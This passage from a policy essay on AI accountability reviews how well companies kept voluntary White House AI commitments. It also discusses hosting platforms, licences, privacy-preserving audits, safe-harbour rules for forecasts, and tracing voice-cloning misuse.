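Voluntary promises are the main alternative to legal duties, and researchers have checked one set of them thoroughly. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight commitments on AI, including outside testing, watermarks, and public reports on the limits and risks of their models. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

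On average, the companies met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, met 37 per cent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but only seven reported on risks to society.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 received zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as both 17 and 23 per cent, because it gives Palantir, a data company, zero in the text and full marks in the detailed table. Both averages are low, although companies have some reason not to publish their security arrangements.

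The highest average, 92 per cent, was for watermarks and other ways of marking synthetic content, but it is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and were counted as keeping the promise. The average for the other eight was about 84 per cent. A claim can look well kept for the same reason if it covers the wrong population.

Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, compared with about half expected by chance. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. It is unclear, for instance, when a company has finished "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting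 some abuse.

They recommend that future commitments define the goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, fit each company's business, and include a public report after, say, six months. The report should make clear what the company did that it would not have done anyway. This would make the comparison that is now missing part of the commitment. They also praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken, but stress that the page doesn't prove those actions were enough.

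### Small projects

Duties of this kind could be more than the volunteers and university groups who publish many open tools can manage. Three researchers releasing a voice cloner can't pay an auditor, and Wan and colleagues needed a year to collect and score the disclosures of 13 large companies. Rules that apply only above a certain number of users, like those in the Digital Services Act, avoid this problem but exempt a small project whose software spreads widely.

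Websites that host models could take over some of the work. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) argues that sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai could act as an access point for regulation, and describes how unprepared they were. In 2022 a YouTuber trained a language model on posts from a notorious 4chan board, let it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The site had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without the one-click features, but the staff then decided to block it altogether.

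Hosts already count downloads and could publish the number of complaints beside them, so a small team would only have to write its forecast. But strict hosts may lose the worst users to lax ones. Civitai's share of deepfake variants was far higher than Hugging Face's, and both sites were easy to reach.

Licences can also help. In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, David Widder, who led the study of face-swapping volunteers, discusses licences that forbid particular harmful uses. Companies' lawyers read licences closely, even though anonymous abusers will ignore them. A licence could therefore require any company that builds a product on a free model to report its totals, without burdening the volunteers.

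### Private logs

The records that would settle many release claims contain people's conversations, voices and pictures. A patient who uses a cloned voice to talk to her family would not want an auditor to hear those conversations, and a sample of 100,000 clips would include some like hers.

Researchers can often work from totals. Anthropic's system Clio sorts a batch of conversations into groups by subject and has Claude label the groups, which can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. A company can also add random noise to a published count so that it gives almost nothing away about any single record, a method called differential privacy. For a privacy setting ε of 0.1, the standard method draws noise with a typical size of

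$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} \approx 14$$

Whether or not a given clip is in the records then changes the probability of any published figure by at most about 11 per cent. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 abusive clips. (Protecting a customer who made hundreds of clips would take proportionally more noise.)

Totals can't show whether the company classified the clips correctly, so an independent reviewer still has to check some of them. The EU's rules allow researchers to work inside a secure system that no data leaves. This protects the people in the records, but Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that it makes the findings hard for other researchers to reproduce.

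### Less candour

If companies can be sued for missed forecasts, they will stop making them and use vague phrases that pass legal review, such as "overwhelmingly positive". Some of this caution already exists. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that, after suspending the account behind the fake Biden call, ElevenLabs said it could not comment on specific incidents.

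Other fields have addressed this problem by protecting honest disclosure. American securities law protects a company that publishes a forecast with proper warnings, unless its managers knew the forecast was false. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar law could require developers to publish a forecast and the data needed to check it, so that they could no longer gain by saying nothing. It could punish missing or falsified data but not honest forecasting errors.

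It also isn't clear that companies stay candid without regulation. Their transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025, when nearly all disclosure was voluntary, although a change in the index makes the size of the fall uncertain.

### Tracing harm to a tool

Even an honest developer often can't tell how much harm its own tool did. When a tool is hosted, the host is in the best position to find out, because it can compare a suspicious clip with its records. A host could promise to answer every trace request from police or journalists within a week, and publish how many it received and how many matched. That would give a minimum count of confirmed misuse, since it would include only the cases that somebody brought.

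Open weights leave no such records, but some traces survive. Civitai's listings state which model each variant comes from, which let Hawkins and colleagues compare Flux with Stable Diffusion. Telephone fraud usually leaves no trace of the tool used. A developer can then only make a claim about all voice cloners together, using the steps of Kapoor and colleagues' marginal risk framework to assess what the release adds. Several companies could jointly commit to a limit on cloned-voice fraud, measured by a survey, and to tightening their consent checks together if the survey showed fraud above that limit. Each would then have a reason to care how careful the others were.
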